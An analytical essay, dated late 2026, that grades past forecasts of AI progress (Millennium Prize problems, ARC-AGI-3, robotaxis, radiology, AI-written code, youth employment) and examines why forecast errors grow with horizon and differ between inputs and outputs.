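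### A Millennium Prize problem by 2030

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In August and September 2025, 277 of them gave the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Their median forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives medians of 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters.

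The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least 50% for 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarizes their reasons. Optimists pointed to Olympiad gold medals and computers' ability to check proofs. Pessimists thought that solving Olympiad problems, which a gifted student can do in an afternoon with known methods, is weak evidence that AI can solve problems on which mathematicians have spent whole careers. One specialist wrote that AI could apply known techniques but could not do creative mathematics "at all". Others noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years.

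OpenAI's solution came a year later, on 8 September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the open question was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's AI proved such a flow can break down. Up to 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that, with Claude, he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

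Online crowds had made related forecasts. In one, 230 forecasters answered isinlor's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). Only 17 answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024).

| Forecasters | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | October 2023 | A lab could solve such a problem with AI | 50% by 2050 |
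| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | AI solves one or substantially helps | 20% by 2030 |
| isinlor's question | November 2025 | AI solves the next one | 38% |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | AI solves one alone and a journal publishes the proof | 26.5% before 2030 |

Every forecast in the table gave a low probability to what happened, though the events they covered differ. The most recent was made less than three months before OpenAI announced its result. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started its own attempt after hearing rumours. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use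 of its products had helped to improve its models. The pair's possible contribution complicates a question about AI working alone, but not LEAP's question, which also counts substantial help from AI.

### Solved, but not yet accepted

LEAP's question remains unresolved because it depends on the Clay Institute, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The award for the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier, came more than seven years after publication. The Riemann proof may take even longer to qualify because Alpöge released code instead of a conventional paper.

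Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, read these rules and gave a probability of 2% for 2027. He will get an excellent score for that year (lower is better), even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. For 2030, he gave 40%, twice the panel's median. The scores for 2030 depend on how quickly the Clay Institute acts.

| Forecast for 2030 | Brier score if accepted in time | Brier score if not |
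|---|---|---|
| Panel's expert median, 20.4% | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

If the paperwork is slow, the panel will look like the better forecaster of AI. Some panelists lowered their numbers because of the two-year rule, so the 20% partly reflects their expectations about the Clay Institute, and we can't tell from the data how much. A question meant to warn of new abilities should resolve when someone demonstrates the ability, for example with a computer-checked proof.

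### Thirty-two problems in six months

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) offers broader evidence than two famous proofs, which might be flukes. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. The most resolved in any earlier year was four, so the annualized rate was 16 times the previous record.

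Counts of newly solved problems can overstate recent progress, because lists of open problems are sometimes out of date. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, the keeper of a website on the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems changed 111 of them from open to solved, but some had been solved years before (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Such delays are less likely for the 100 most-discussed problems, because a solution to one of those rarely goes unnoticed.

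The number of solutions also depends on how many problems a company tries. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 problems after giving its model about 4,000. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted. They put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result, which is low enough for a company to solve hundreds of problems even if it fails on most of those it tries.

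Few people predicted this wave, even shortly before it. On 14 August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concluded that mathematics had probably sped up but that the change was hard to measure, even though the number of new papers in some areas had doubled within a year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result 25 days later.

### From under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

AI improved just as abruptly on ARC-AGI-3, a test unrelated to advanced mathematics. It puts a model into small, unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

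That result, which ARC Prize verified and Mowshowitz reported, came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. On the fairest comparison, scores therefore rose from under 1% in March to 79% eight months later, which is still a very large gain. The adapted setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 30 points without any change to the model or its training compute, so a forecaster would have had to predict both how capable the model would be and how testers would run it.

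### Could input trends have predicted the timing?

Published figures on training compute gave no reason to expect 2026 to be unusual. The largest known training run was still Grok 4's, from 2025, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used far less compute. Even if training compute had kept growing fivefold a year and algorithms had improved threefold a year, effective compute would have grown about sixfold between March and November, the same as in any other eight months on that trend.

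To turn that growth into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how ability depends on effective compute. Test scores often follow an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the ARC-AGI-3 score follows a logistic curve, a standard curve of this shape, and rose from 1% to 79% as effective compute grew sixfold. The same growth would have raised the score to only 16% on a curve half as steep, and to almost 100% on one twice as steep. In March, every model was at the bottom of the curve, where the three cases look alike.

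Open problems are even harder to forecast because they have no partial scores to extrapolate from. Respondents' views about which inputs matter were little help in the 2023 survey. They thought a slower fall in the price of computing would have held back AI more than a cut in any other input they considered, including researchers' effort and funding. Prices kept falling, but the date they forecast for solving a Millennium problem was still wrong by more than 20 years.

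OpenAI is the best test of whether inputs predict results, because it knew exactly what had gone into its model. Its researchers had also seen what the company called a "step change" in the model's performance, according to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). On 1 September they set the model to work on all six remaining Millennium problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, one of the researchers. The agents had a solution to one of them by 5 September. Outsiders had only estimates of training compute, so they had little chance of predicting a result that OpenAI's own researchers did not expect four days earlier.

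Capability results gave a better warning, though a vague one. Early in 2026, Epoch AI wrote on its *FrontierMath* page on open problems that AI had still struggled with high-school mathematics in mid-2024, but was solving problems meant for top experts by the end of 2025. Epoch AI correctly predicted that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved, but didn't say how famous those problems would be. Cotra had much of the same evidence when she predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By the summer she had decided that her prediction had failed, although she wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* that the case was more ambiguous than she had first thought.

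The most accurate public forecast of the solution date came from someone with inside knowledge of one research project. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem and might need a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. He was right about the problem, and his forecast was only about two months too early, but luck played a part because a different company's AI solved it.

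Hassabis's remark was the biggest influence on Mayland's forecast of 40%, and LEAP's more optimistic experts often cited it. The pessimists mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate promotion. Discounting a chief executive's promises is usually sensible, but in this case it made their forecasts worse.

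## Forecasts of driverless cars, automated coding and lost jobs

Forecasts about the use of AI and its effect on jobs depend on much more than what AI can do. OpenAI's agents had to solve the Navier–Stokes problem only once, but a driverless taxi has to complete trip after trip in traffic, at a price passengers will pay, in a city that allows it on the road. The table lists five well-known forecasts.

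| Forecast | Made | Due | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford will sell driverless taxis in high volume | August 2016 | 2021 | Wrong |
| AI will do better than radiologists | 2016 | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Wrong about the job, unsettled for reading images |
| AI will write 90% of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Late at Anthropic, wrong for the industry |
| 47% of US employment is at high risk of automation | 2013 | No firm date | Impossible to grade |
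| AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | May 2025 | 2026 to 2030 | Too early to grade |

### Driverless taxis

In a 2016 press release, reprinted by Electrek (2016), Ford said it would deliver a "high-volume, fully autonomous" car for ride services in 2021. The car would have no steering wheel or pedals and would have level 4 autonomy, meaning it would do all the driving under certain conditions, such as within one part of a city. According to Korosec's *Ford Is Planning To Mass Produce Self-Driving Taxis By 2021* (2016), Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, expected that removing the driver would cut the cost of a ride five- to tenfold. Ford never sold such a car, and Argo AI, the driverless-car company it had backed, closed in 2022.

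Other companies made similar promises. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true by then, according to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

Brooks uses a strict standard. He doesn't count a taxi as driverless if it can call a remote employee for help, which all the American services do. Most passengers would probably count it. By that looser standard, Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a small paid driverless service near Phoenix in 2020. It was giving more than 500,000 rides a week in spring 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*) and operated in 15 US cities by late October (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Large-scale service therefore took about ten years, twice as long as Ford had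 allowed.

Brooks's predictions from 2018 were closer than the executives', but one of them may have been too pessimistic. He expected no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city before 2032. He concedes that Waymo has offered what looks like such a service in San Francisco since 2024, but notes that its cars rely on remote helpers and are less flexible than human drivers about where they pick up and drop off passengers. In January 2026 he noted that Waymo planned to grow from five US cities to ten during the year; it reached 15. His prediction that such services will not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 looks safer, because the 15 cities Waymo lists as next would bring it to only 30.

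Tesla has deployed robotaxis more slowly than its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised. In October 2025 he said the company would have 500 in Austin by the end of the year, but a month later he spoke of doubling a fleet of about 30. A year later Tesla's cars drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's for one week, but Waymo still drove seven times as many nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

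Reliability explains much of the delay. A car that handles almost every situation still needs someone to deal with the rest. Hubbard (2026) analyzed regulatory data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* and found that Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026. That is about four times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles. Brooks had put it at once every few miles, though he described this only as what people believe. The two figures may measure different things, since a car can send a query to remote staff without needing to stop.

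Rare events can produce many requests for human help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The company had programmed the cars to treat a dark light as a stop sign, but sometimes to request confirmation from a person first. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary taxis blocked intersections.

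Accidents bring liability and regulation. General Motors' driverless service, Cruise, was the early leader in San Francisco until one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. Brooks writes that Cruise was not entirely open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later. Regulators also decide which cars may operate and where. In 2016 California's draft rules barred cars without a steering wheel or brake pedal, which ruled out Ford's design, though Fields did not seem worried. Ten years later Waymo still needed the state's approval to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego.

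Cost may be the main limit now. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Waymo's share of that loss is uncertain because the division includes other businesses. But Hubbard found that 48% of the miles Waymo drove in California that quarter had no passenger aboard, and the need for remote help grew with miles driven, paid or unpaid. Fields's estimate also left out small jobs that a human driver does without extra pay. Waymo pays gig workers about $20 to visit a stuck car for tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

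### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then adding that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that two other leading AI researchers were on stage with Hinton and neither objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction about software from his advice to stop training radiologists.

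The 2016 advice to stop entering radiology was bad. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employed 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. One hospital can't represent a profession, but the American College of Radiology also expects the number of radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years, though that is less than 1% a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts their average salary in 2025 at $571,000.

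It is harder to say whether the prediction was wrong, because a hospital might keep all its radiologists even if software read scans better than they did. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects a radiologist and an AI system to interpret most medical images together, but this forecast can't be graded because it has no date.

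The narrower claim about images would not have justified the advice, because radiologists do more than read images. They advise other doctors on which scan to order and what a result means for treatment, talk to patients, and carry out procedures such as scan-guided biopsies. Software that takes over part of the reading makes them faster. At the Mayo Clinic, one AI tool saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on every kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). If faster reading leads doctors to order more scans, a hospital may need as many radiologists as before.

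Regulation and liability have affected AI in medical imaging differently than they affected driverless cars. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared hundreds of AI tools for medical imaging, so it has not kept them out of hospitals. But it cleared nearly all of them to assist a doctor, who still signs the report and can be sued over a missed tumour. A hospital that removed the doctor would have to find someone else to accept that liability.

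Predictions like Hinton's also led some acquaintances of a writer in The New Republic to choose other careers. The writer was in the third year of college when Hinton spoke and in the second year of hospital training eight years later. Because training takes this long, a decision made in 2016 affects how many radiologists hospitals have in the 2030s. Anyone who took Hinton's advice was therefore betting on conditions much further ahead than the five or ten years in his forecast.

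### Ninety percent of whose code?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, on 10 March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He added, in a qualification that most retellings omit, that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, settle its overall design, fit it to other people's code and judge whether it was secure (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

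Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Even on the most generous reading, that he meant Anthropic's own, his prediction didn't come true on time. About seven months after the speech, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote around half of the lines merged into the company's shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting all useful code, including single-use scripts, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Amodei had recently told an interviewer that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when pressed, he said it held on many teams but not uniformly.

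In January 2026 Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). The company's official figure is lower. An October securities filing put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90% (Infobae, 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). If the share passed 90% at some point between January and September, Amodei's prediction came true at one company 10 to 18 months after he made it. That is about two to four times the four and a half months at the middle of his range.

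Amodei was wrong about the industry as a whole. In most other businesses, AI was writing about 20% to 40% of code in January 2026, according to Fortune, up from almost nothing three years earlier. More capable AI can't explain most of Anthropic's lead, because Cherny said he used Claude Code and Opus 4.5, which any company could buy. Anthropic's programmers know these tools unusually well, and the company has a reason to make them use its own product as much as possible. The work that Amodei expected programmers to keep doing probably also takes longer at a bank with decades of old code than at a young AI company.

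The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to how much faster the work goes. Suppose a programmer spends 30% of her time writing code and the rest on design, meetings and checking. If AI does 90% of the writing and adds no extra checking, her work takes 73% of the time it took before (70% plus a tenth of 30%), so she becomes 1.4 times as fast. AI also produces code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, which raises its share without adding much value. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive. Anthropic reported in its filing that it produced more than 45 times as much code per engineer as in 2024, while METR estimated in November that the company's AI progress was only about twice as fast as its historical rate.

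At Davos in January 2026, Amodei predicted that AI might be six to twelve months away from handling most of the work of software engineers, which puts the later deadline in January 2027. This is a much stronger claim than the first prediction because it also covers design and checking.

### Two claims about lost jobs

The claim that 47% of American jobs are at risk from computers comes from *The Future of Employment*, which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford published in 2013. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They trained an algorithm on those judgments and on descriptions of how much each occupation depends on dexterity, creativity and social skill, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of US employment in occupations with a probability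 above 70%.

Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could technically do over an unspecified period, perhaps "a decade or two". They did not predict how many jobs would disappear, which also depends on wages, regulation and what employers want. Neither high employment in 2026 nor any future unemployment rate can therefore show whether their estimates were right.

Frey and Osborne's method treats an occupation as a single unit, although most people's jobs mix tasks that a computer could do with tasks that it couldn't. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) used data on the tasks that individual workers do, and estimated that only 9% of jobs were at high risk. Frey and Osborne thought most transport and office jobs were at risk, and many people now expect losses in office work. But they put the probability of automating the work of application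 software developers at about 4%, and AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic.

Amodei gave a more specific warning in May 2025, when he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. The word "could" makes the warning hard to grade even then, but because it has numbers and a deadline, we can check whether events are moving towards it.

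### Young workers in exposed jobs

Unemployment is not yet moving that way. The US rate was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

However, the national unemployment rate can hide a fall in hiring within a small group. Suppose that the most exposed occupations would normally employ five million people in their early twenties, and that employers hire 19% fewer, or 950,000 people. Even if none of them found other work, unemployment would rise by only about 0.6 percentage points, given an American labour force of roughly 170 million. If they stayed in education, it wouldn't rise at all.

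In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyzed payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

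About half of the gap comes from job growth in the less exposed occupations. According to the same economists' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. That fall is roughly 3% a year. Employment in the exposed group would have to fall by about 14% a year from June 2026, more than four times as fast, to reach half its 2022 level by May 2030. These workers are only a rough stand-in for the entry-level office jobs that Amodei had in mind.

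Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. Job losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, and employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist their work. Young workers have lost ground in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge, which language models reproduce well, while experienced workers have gained in jobs that rely on skills learned through practice.

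That pattern is consistent with AI as a cause, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't establish that AI caused it. Fortune reported that critics objected as soon as the first version came out in 2025. The gap remains when the economists leave out technology firms and computer jobs, and when they allow for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, part of it was visible before AI tools were widely used, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to the exact method.

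Other countries provide a partial check. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) cites studies that found similar effects on the hiring of young exposed workers in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so AI can hardly explain the earliest part of the decline. The French result is close to the American one. Permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026).

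Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring (reported by Head Topics, 2026, in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a generally weak market for young workers. In the American data, employment grew in less exposed jobs, so a general slump is a less convincing explanation there. The evidence so far supports a modest effect of uncertain size on the hiring of young people in some countries, far smaller than the losses Amodei warned of.

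Several factors could be preventing larger job losses. Entry-level jobs include tasks that AI still does unreliably, someone has to answer for the AI's mistakes, and firms have to reorganize their work before they can do without junior employees. Employers can also shrink a team by not replacing people who leave, which is cheaper than dismissing staff but takes years. None of these studies measures how much each factor contributes.

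### When use outran the forecasts

Although AI spread more slowly than expected in these cases, it sometimes spreads faster. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was almost twice what the AI Digest's respondents had predicted a year earlier. A chatbot reaches its customers through phones and computers they already own. It needs no permit for each new city, and a user who gets a bad answer can usually ask again. Customers can also pay for it long before it is good enough to replace anyone, so revenue can grow quickly while employment hardly changes.

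Choosing famous predictions also biases the sample, because people remember the bold ones that failed. The annual State of AI Report is a better sample in this respect. Since 2018 it has ended with predictions for the next twelve months, which it grades a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 came true and 13 partly came true.

Its predictions from 2018 to 2024 about AI companies' products, behaviour and adoption scored 75%, counting partial successes as half, compared with 44% for hardware and 38% for investment. These scores run against the belief that inputs are easier to forecast than outputs. But they are based on only ten, eight and four predictions, and many of the misses on hardware and investment concerned particular mergers and share prices rather than the amount of computing power or money going into AI. Other misses had the direction right but the date wrong. In 2023, for example,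 the writers predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. They marked this as a miss in 2024 but say that it has since happened.

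## Why errors about inputs and outputs differ

Forecasters were wrong by a factor of 17 about one input, the compute in the largest training run of 2025, but were within a point on one output, the best FrontierMath score of the same year. The table lists the main forecasts whose results we now know, with inputs first. A plain number in the last column is an error in orders of magnitude. Where a ratio would make little sense, the column gives the error in points or years, or the probability forecasters gave to what happened.

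| Quantity | Method | Years ahead | Forecast | Result | Forecast was | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, 2025 | Cotra's model | 5 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ | Too low | 0.10 |
| Gain in algorithmic efficiency, 2020–2025 | Cotra's adjusted trend | 5 | 3.7-fold | About 240-fold | Too low | 1.82 |
| Largest training run, 2025 | Metaculus professionals | 3 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ | Too low | 1.24 |
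| Fastest supercomputer, 2025 | Metaculus professionals | 3 | 4.1 exaFLOPS | 1.8 | Too high | 0.36 |
| Graphics performance per dollar, 2022 | Metaculus crowd | 0.8 | 68.8 | 23.2 | Too high | 0.47 |
| Most expensive training run, 2024 | Superforecasters | 2 | $35 million | $178 million | Too low | 0.71 |
| Operations per dollar, 2024 | Superforecasters | 2 | 0.7 × 10¹⁸ | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | Too low | 0.78 |
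| Largest disclosed text dataset, 2025 | Trend | 2.5 | 9.3 trillion tokens | 36 trillion | Too low | 0.59 |
| Five cloud companies' capex, 2026 | Analysts | 2 | $284 billion | About $799 billion | Too low | 0.45 |
| Data-center electricity, 2026 | IEA projection | 2 | 640 TWh | About 570 | Too high | 0.05 |
| Revenue of three AI companies, 2025 | AI Digest survey | 1 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low | 0.28 |
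| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | *AI 2027* | 0.7 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Too low | 0.05 |
| Americans most worried about technology, 2025 | AI Digest survey | 1 | 2% | 0.6% | Too high | 0.51 |
| MATH score, 2022 | Hypermind crowd | 1 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low | Under 5% chance |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Superforecasters | 3 | 2.3% chance | Yes | Too low | 2.3% chance |
| Cybench score, 2025 | AI Digest survey | 1 | 62% | 82% | Too low | 20 points |
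| SWE-bench Verified score, 2025 | AI Digest survey | 1 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high | 7 points |
| Millennium Prize problem by 2030 | LEAP experts | 5 | 20% chance | Solved in 2026, not yet accepted | Too low | 20% chance |
| Driverless taxis in high volume | Ford | 5 | 2021 | About 2026, by Waymo | Too early | 5 years |

### Three beliefs about forecasting

The table provides little evidence that inputs are easier to forecast than outputs. The ten input forecasts missed by a median of about 0.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of more than three. The three output forecasts with errors on the same scale missed by 0.05, 0.28 and 0.51 orders of magnitude. But those three were made at most a year ahead, while most of the input forecasts were made two to five years ahead.

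Two forecasts of dollar amounts for 2025, both made about a year ahead, allow a fairer comparison. Analysts underestimated the cloud companies' capex by 0.16 orders of magnitude, and AI Digest respondents underestimated AI revenue by 0.28. The input forecast was closer, but capex was also growing more slowly. A forecast of no change would have missed capex by 0.24 and revenue by 0.68. Compared with that forecast, the analysts' error was about a third smaller, and the survey respondents' error was almost 60% smaller.

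Inputs seem easier to forecast when most of the quantity already exists or is on order. The IEA's electricity forecast and *AI 2027*'s predictions of compute for the following months are the best examples.

Trend extrapolation has usually been more accurate than judgment. Simple trends did better than the forecasters on the largest training run, its cost, and capex in 2025 and 2026, though some of these results benefit from hindsight because the growth rates come partly from later measurements. Trends did badly when the growth rate changed, as it did for capex in 2024 and for public supercomputers after 2022.

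Research on other technologies also favors forecasting from trends. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked forecasts of energy costs against the values observed in 2019. Statistical models came closer than experts, and the models' ranges included the observed value more often. Adding information to a trend doesn't necessarily improve the forecast much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time alone with forecasts based on the total number of units produced. Production data improved the forecasts only slightly, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

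One-year benchmark forecasts seem to have improved since 2021 on tests where models are already making progress. In their first year, the Hypermind forecasters predicted a gain on MATH that was only 13% of the actual gain. On the four AI Digest benchmarks scored in percent, respondents predicted gains for 2025 that were between 57% and 127% of the actual gains. But these were different people forecasting different tests, and the AI Digest's audience expected unusually fast progress. Forecasters still had little idea when AI would solve famous open problems.

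The table also contains fewer independent cases than rows. Two rows are checked against the same figure, Grok 4's training compute. The size and cost of training runs, capex and AI revenue all rose because a few companies invested heavily in AI at the same time, so a forecaster who didn't expect that would have been wrong about all of them. The ten input rows therefore contain perhaps six separate tests.

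Evidence about outputs is concentrated too. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) collected 71 quantitative results on AI progress and found that 52 came from METR's time-horizon program. On a standard index, this is as concentrated as having fewer than two equally large sources. Any precise claim about how much forecasting accuracy differs between inputs and outputs would therefore be unjustified.

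### How errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer a way to judge how large an error we should expect. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year's change is a constant growth rate plus a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so a bad year lowers every later value. If a forecaster estimates the growth rate from the last m yearly changes and extends it t years, then

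Error variance = s² × (t + t²/m)

where s² is the variance of one year's shock. The first term comes from shocks that have not happened yet. There are t of them and their variances add up to s²t. The second comes from error in the estimated growth rate. An average of m changes has variance s²/m, and multiplying the rate by t years multiplies its variance by t². When t equals m, the two terms are equal. Beyond that, most of the error comes from not knowing the growth rate well enough.

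Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and DNA sequencing. Using only the data available at each past date, they estimated growth from five yearly changes and made about 6,400 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Shocks tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress often precedes another.

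Suppose a quantity grows fourfold a year and the forecaster has five yearly changes to work from. Suppose also that s is 0.2 orders of magnitude, so a typical shock multiplies or divides the quantity by 1.6.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Standard error from the formula | Standard error with doubled variance | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times today's value | 0.22 | 0.31 | 2 |
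| 3 | 64 times | 0.44 | 0.62 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,024 times | 0.63 | 0.89 | 8 |

By this measure, the Metaculus professionals' error of 1.24 after three years was about twice the standard error. Extrapolating fourfold growth would have missed the same target by 0.47, which is an ordinary error. Cotra's error of 0.10 after five years was unusually small. With a standard error of 0.89, a forecaster would come that close only about one time in eleven.

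The formula also suggests that many forecasters gave ranges that were too narrow. For a two-year forecast in this example, a 90% range would extend a factor of six above and below the central value. The superforecasters' range for the most expensive training run extended only a factor of two above their median of $35 million. A factor of six would have put the top of the range at $210 million, above the actual $178 million. Open Philanthropy found the same overconfidence in its Metaculus tournament. When the crowd was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

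Fast growth makes errors larger, whether the quantity is an input or an output. Across Farmer and Lafond's technologies, s was roughly three-quarters of the yearly growth rate, both in logarithms. If that ratio held at fourfold yearly growth, s would be 0.47 and every standard error in the table would more than double. This is an extrapolation, because the fastest technology in their sample, DNA sequencing, improved only about 2.3-fold a year. But the relationship fits the comparison of capex with revenue, where the faster-growing quantity had the larger error.

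### From ability to scores, dates and effects

Outputs are harder to forecast when the forecaster has to convert one quantity into another. For a benchmark score, the size of the error depends on the model's position on the S-shaped curve relating score to effective compute. Suppose this curve is logistic, and a tenfold gain in effective compute raises a model's score on some test from 18% to 82%. The table shows the effect of underestimating effective compute by a factor of two.

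| Forecast score | Actual score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 7 |
| 50% | 71% | 21 |
| 95% | 98% | 3 |

The same mistake about ability produces an error in points seven times as large in the middle of the curve as near the top, so points are a poor measure of a forecaster's skill. Measuring errors in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the score divided by what remains to 100%, corrects for this if the curve is logistic. By this measure, the AI Digest forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld were about equally wrong (0.55 and 0.57), although one missed by 7 points and the other by 13. The worst survey forecast for 2025, for Cybench, missed by 1.0, about half as much as the Hypermind forecast of the 2022 MATH score (1.9).

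Changes to the test add further error. METR revised its time-horizon tasks, and Costa compared seven systems measured on both versions. A doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so the same models' doubling time would appear 17% shorter on the new version. Because the comparison covers only seven systems, the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice that size.

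Many safety questions ask when AI will reach a certain level, and then the rule is:

Error in the date = error in the level ÷ growth rate

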